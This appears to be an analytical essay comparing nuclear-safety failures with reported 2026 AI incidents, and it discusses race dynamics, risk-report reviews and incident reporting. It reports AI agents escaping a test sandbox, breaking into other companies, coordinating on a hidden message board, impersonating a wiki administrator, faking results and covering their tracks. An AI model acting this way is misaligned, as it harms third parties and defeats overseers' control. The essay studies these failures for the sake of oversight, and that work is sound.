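People who handle nuclear weapons and people who test or use AI have made some of the same mistakes. The table compares six patterns from the nuclear record with the incidents of 2026. Both sets of cases are known for what went wrong, so matches are easy to find. The verdicts therefore depend on whether the mistakes had similar causes.

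| Pattern | Nuclear case | Case from 2026 | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings stop below the decision-makers | Carter was annoyed that nobody told him at once about the 1979 false alarm | Leaders of OpenAI's July response did not know about the agents' message board | Yes |
| People or machines confuse tests with reality | NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack as real | Claude models treated real companies as part of a simulation | Yes, in reverse |
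| Work resumes after the repair of one fault | NORAD restricted its test computer, and then a chip failed | OpenAI rebuilt its package store, and agents got out again within about a day of the restart | Yes |
| Safeguards add links that can fail | A bomber watching the Thule radar could have crashed into it | A service that spared agents a direct internet connection became their way out | Partly |
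| Safety depends on one person's hesitation | Petrov doubted his computer | A software maintainer refused to help an agent in the British test | Partly |
| Organizations investigate themselves | India never published its BrahMos inquiry | OpenAI set the limits of METR's study, and the Pentagon has not released its Minab findings | Yes, but AI developers disclosed more |

Warnings got lost in both fields because large organizations divide their work. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this "structural secrecy", which can occur without anyone hiding anything. At OpenAI, and perhaps before the Minab strike, decision-makers lacked information that others in their organization had. Nuclear commands sometimes also hid information deliberately, as the Strategic Air Command did with its flights over Thule.

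In 1979, officers saw a simulated attack that appeared real, while Claude mistook a real company for part of an exercise. An officer who sees an apparent attack has a strong reason to check it, because acting on it could start a war, and the officers in 1979 had direct sensor data to check it against. An agent that thinks a real company is part of an exercise has much less reason to check. Claude also had no independent source to consult, only some clues and a false statement from its testers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same partner had built the tests in all four incidents, so one misunderstanding probably explains most of them.

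NORAD and OpenAI both first fixed the part that had failed and made broader changes only after a second failure. NORAD took about seven months to reach that point. OpenAI announced its new rules about seven weeks after the July repair, but by then its agents had broken into another company.

The evidence that added safeguards cause accidents is weaker. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the test environment's only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service. Sagan worries about extra barriers that cause new accidents, but this was a gap in a barrier. The monitoring tool is a closer match, because its credentials were among the secrets that agents read in July. But that tool also raised the alarm, so OpenAI was better off with it.

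One person's hesitation could stop a nuclear launch because every launch order has to pass through a few people. Hundreds of agents working in parallel are harder to stop this way. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing to attack, the chance that all of them would refuse would be less than one in a thousand. The actual agents' decisions were not independent, because they read one another's messages.

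AI developers have been more open about their failures than most nuclear organizations were. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, and then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Readers can compare two investigations of the British incident, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report on the institute's website. OpenAI's record is less consistent. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as another message board, imitating an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public learned of it in September.

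### Where the comparison breaks down

Some critics reject any comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons have centralized control and clear physical constraints, which AI systems lack. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) accepts this point and compares AI to nuclear power plants instead, since both are useful technologies that could cause a catastrophe by accident. The objection matters less for the patterns in the table, which concern how organizations handle information and blame. But four differences affect how far the nuclear cases apply to AI.

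The first difference is that rival companies build frontier AI, while governments own nuclear arsenals. A company that pauses loses time to competitors and may lose customers. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which makes outside review harder. Organizations that do not share a chain of command also have to learn from one another. For example, OpenAI's announcement in July did not lead the British institute to rethink its own tests in time.

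Developers also don't face the threat of retaliation on which Waltz based his argument. A government that launches a missile may lose its cities, but a company whose agents break into another company faces embarrassment, investigations and perhaps lawsuits. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and an indictment or sanctions might follow.

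Liability is a partial substitute for retaliation. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, so following common practice is not a sufficient defense. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, although most tugboats had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse an open internet connection by showing that others had left theirs open. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. The United States recognized this limit for nuclear power in 1957, when it capped liability at the most insurance the industry could get.

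The absence of retaliation weakens the always/never dilemma, which is a large advantage. OpenAI loses some computing time if it stops a run because of a false alarm, whereas a nuclear force that stands down after mistaking a real alarm for a false one may lose the ability to strike back. It is therefore easier for OpenAI to make pausing the default, as it has done, than for a missile force. This advantage shrinks when armed forces use AI in a war, as they did in Iran.

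The third difference is that AI agents act by themselves and, unlike warheads, can look for ways around their safeguards. A crossed wire is very unlikely to produce the pulses that close a strong link, a safety switch in a warhead, but an agent could search for the right pattern. Agents may find in the first week a flaw that an accident would expose once in a million runs, if finding it helps them finish a task. Estimates of failure based on random faults therefore do not carry over to AI agents. However, developers can test the same model in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody could do with a human commander such as Captain Savitsky.

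Finally, AI has already produced many small failures to learn from. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Frequent failures are much easier to measure. In the British test, nine of 43 runs were bad, which puts the true rate for Mythos 5 under those conditions between roughly 11 and 35 per cent. That range is far narrower than the one Barrett and colleagues gave for accidental nuclear war, but it covers only small misbehaviour in one test. Nobody knows how often such misbehaviour would lead to a catastrophe, and the nuclear estimates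 lack the equivalent figure.

### Cheap accidents and the lessons people take from them

Optimists think small failures will help build the institutions AI needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) bases this argument on the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it spread out of control. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know one another's phone numbers stopped it. The scare led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates responses to such attacks.

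The essay calls the worm a "cheap" accident because it was domestic and investigators could work out its author's motives. It argues that people should treat such accidents as a gift, and that governments should prepare to respond to escaped experiments before they ban whole categories of them. It also acknowledges that building institutions was slow. CERT started with four part-time workers, some with no security background, and a working international network took more than 15 years. The essay wrongly says that the truth about Hugging Face emerged weeks later in a conference talk. OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

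The nuclear record partly supports this argument. The crashes at Palomares and Thule led to a new safety standard and safer warheads without a bomb first exploding in a city. But the earlier crash at Goldsboro did not end the armed flights, and officials later cited the absence of nuclear explosions as a reason to delay repairs.

Barkett and colleagues do not discuss the essay, but their argument implies that an accident that does little harm can instead feed the normalization of deviance. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in its rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. In time, engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. OpenAI's on-call staff reasoned similarly in June when they advised that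 the test run did not need to stop.

Barkett and colleagues attribute this normalization of deviance to four things: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the loss of independent oversight. Their example of the last is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who objected. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers who write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies are in a similar position. Such a developer could follow all its own rules and still drift toward a disaster.

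The paper acknowledges that it cannot prove AI companies are normalizing deviance. Full evidence of normalization comes only after a disaster, and an organization that is learning would also revise its safety policies. AI developers are also far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. To distinguish learning from normalization, the paper proposes looking at why policies change. They should change in response to new safety information if companies are learning, and loosen in response to competition if companies are normalizing deviance.

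The record so far is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute tightened their testing rules soon after their own incidents, which suggests they learned from them. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED. Amodei has defended Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility. Developers seem to learn best when the remedy demands little of them. They have been less willing to keep promises to pause, which could put them behind competitors but would matter most in a catastrophe.

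### Ability and destructive motive

Amodei's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* concerns how many people have the ability to cause mass death and what share of them have the motive. Suppose 100,000 people could make a plague and one in a million of them wanted to. The expected number of dangerous people would be 0.1. If AI gave the ability to 100 million people, and one in 100,000 of this larger and less disciplined group had the motive, the expected number would be 1,000.

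The argument holds for individuals and probably for most governments, since no leader in the nuclear cases seems to have wanted nuclear war for its own sake. But none of the 14 close calls compared earlier began because someone wanted a catastrophe.

The argument once relied on the long training of scientists to keep the ability away from people who have the motive. It now also depends on AI developers' safeguards, which can fail because of a mistake at one company. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results when it tested how much its models could help with biological weapons, and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse them. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in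 the classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. Disclosing the gap led Anthropic to rate one of its chemical and biological risks as more serious than before.

The argument that capability implies restraint is even weaker for AI agents. Training doesn't necessarily link a model's ability to restraint the way a biologist's career does. When Anthropic trained a model on flawed tasks as an experiment, the model became reckless but remained a capable hacker. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work in a team, and these traits also made the attack on Hugging Face more effective.

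### A race between two teams

Another argument for expecting restraint is that the most capable developer can take precautions and still stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) tests this argument with a simple model. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

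A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the rival's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

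*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the rival behind. That level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. At that level, the rival's payoff is 0.05 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader tried a safety of 0.5, the rival would overtake, because that would get it almost 0.3, compared with only 0.1 for staying behind. With a lead of 0.8, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

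In the formula, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead. If both teams' capabilities rose to about ten times the full range of safety, but the gap between them stayed at 0.2, the leader's safety would still be 0.25. The formula gives the best stable outcome, but there are others. If ties go to the leader, a rival that takes no precautions can hold the leader's safety down to Δ, which is 0.2 in the first example.

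The model supports the common assumption in one situation, where each team knows its own ability but not its rival's. A more capable team then expects to be ahead and takes more care. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, a team of ability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team of ability 1.8 or more chooses 1.

The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster when each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more ability matters relative to what a team gains by cutting precautions. The figures below are for two teams with an enmity of 0.8.

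| What the teams know | Maximum ability 0.8 | Maximum ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 70% | 27% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 35% |

In both columns, the teams are safest when they know nothing. The leading AI developers are closer to the bottom row, because they release new models every few weeks and outsiders compare them immediately. More competitors raise the chance of disaster in the bottom row, from 67 to 83 per cent with five teams and a maximum ability of 0.8.

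Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for the rest by showing that careful development is possible. According to a critic's complaints, as listed by Mowshowitz, Anthropic also commented after a White House agreement on AI in September that "you can't do safety from second place". There is a reason to doubt this strategy, because in the model a careful company that catches up with the leader shrinks the lead, and the leader then takes fewer precautions. The strategy can still work if it reduces enmity or leads to binding agreements, since either would make the race safer in the model.

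OpenAI's two-week training pause and its delay of Astra are hard to explain if only the lead matters, since its rivals were close behind. The company may have feared customers, courts and regulators, which the model leaves out. The model also omits organizational control, which is more important, because it assumes that leaders get the safety they choose. Anthropic did not choose to connect its tests to the internet, and a larger lead would not by itself have closed the connection.

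### METR's reasons for calling the risk low

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR gave its opinion on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

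METR judges that Anthropic's models were safe largely because they were not yet very capable, and that this protection will disappear as they improve. This contradicts the common assumption that an actor becomes safer as it becomes more capable. The same worry applies to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed, but it lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

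They may not have long to wait. On November 5, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. The same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

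These reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November work. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The race model partly supports that reason, since knowing a rival's ability usually makes the race more dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the strongest evidence for them.

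### Incident reporting and outside inspection

The law has mostly let developers decide whether to report incidents like those of 2026. California's frontier AI law, in force since January, gives large developers 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident. KQED reported in July that this duty applies only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to tell the public or a government.

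According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. The Next Web reports that the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their providers since August 2026, but some lawyers think a research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

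A reporting rule that applies only after death, injury or catastrophe would have missed the false alarms at NORAD and Serpukhov-15 and the events aboard B-59, none of which hurt anyone. A useful rule for AI would cover near misses and internal tests. It could require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment or reaches a real system without permission, even if it does no damage.

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few were meant for both learning and punishment. People who expect a fine tend to keep quiet, as Sagan would predict. American aviation therefore has separate systems. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from people in the industry, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone. A similar confidential system would protect people less well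 in AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an employer could often guess who had made a report.

Inspectors can look for problems that nobody reports. Toner points out that the White House has in effect begun to require safety tests before companies release their most advanced models, but the tests miss models used only inside the companies, such as the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. She suggests testing each company's best internal model regularly, perhaps every quarter. In the longer run, she suggests adapting the practice of placing resident examiners inside large American banks.

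Anthropic has voluntarily begun something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting the kind of access employees have and would publish its assessments. Companies had also pledged in the White House agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a team's access will matter a great deal. For serious incidents, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. In the OpenAI investigation, METR could not run the main model.

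Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot do the job of a bank examiner. It has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with employees of some AI developers. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The last objection is the most serious, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. In May, for example, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

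A law could give inspectors secure access and protect them from dismissal, but they would still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI developers is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on existing tests may mean only that the model was trained to pass them. In the meantime, inspectors could check simpler things, such as whether a test environment is sealed, who can stop a run, and whether anyone followed up on the last alarm.
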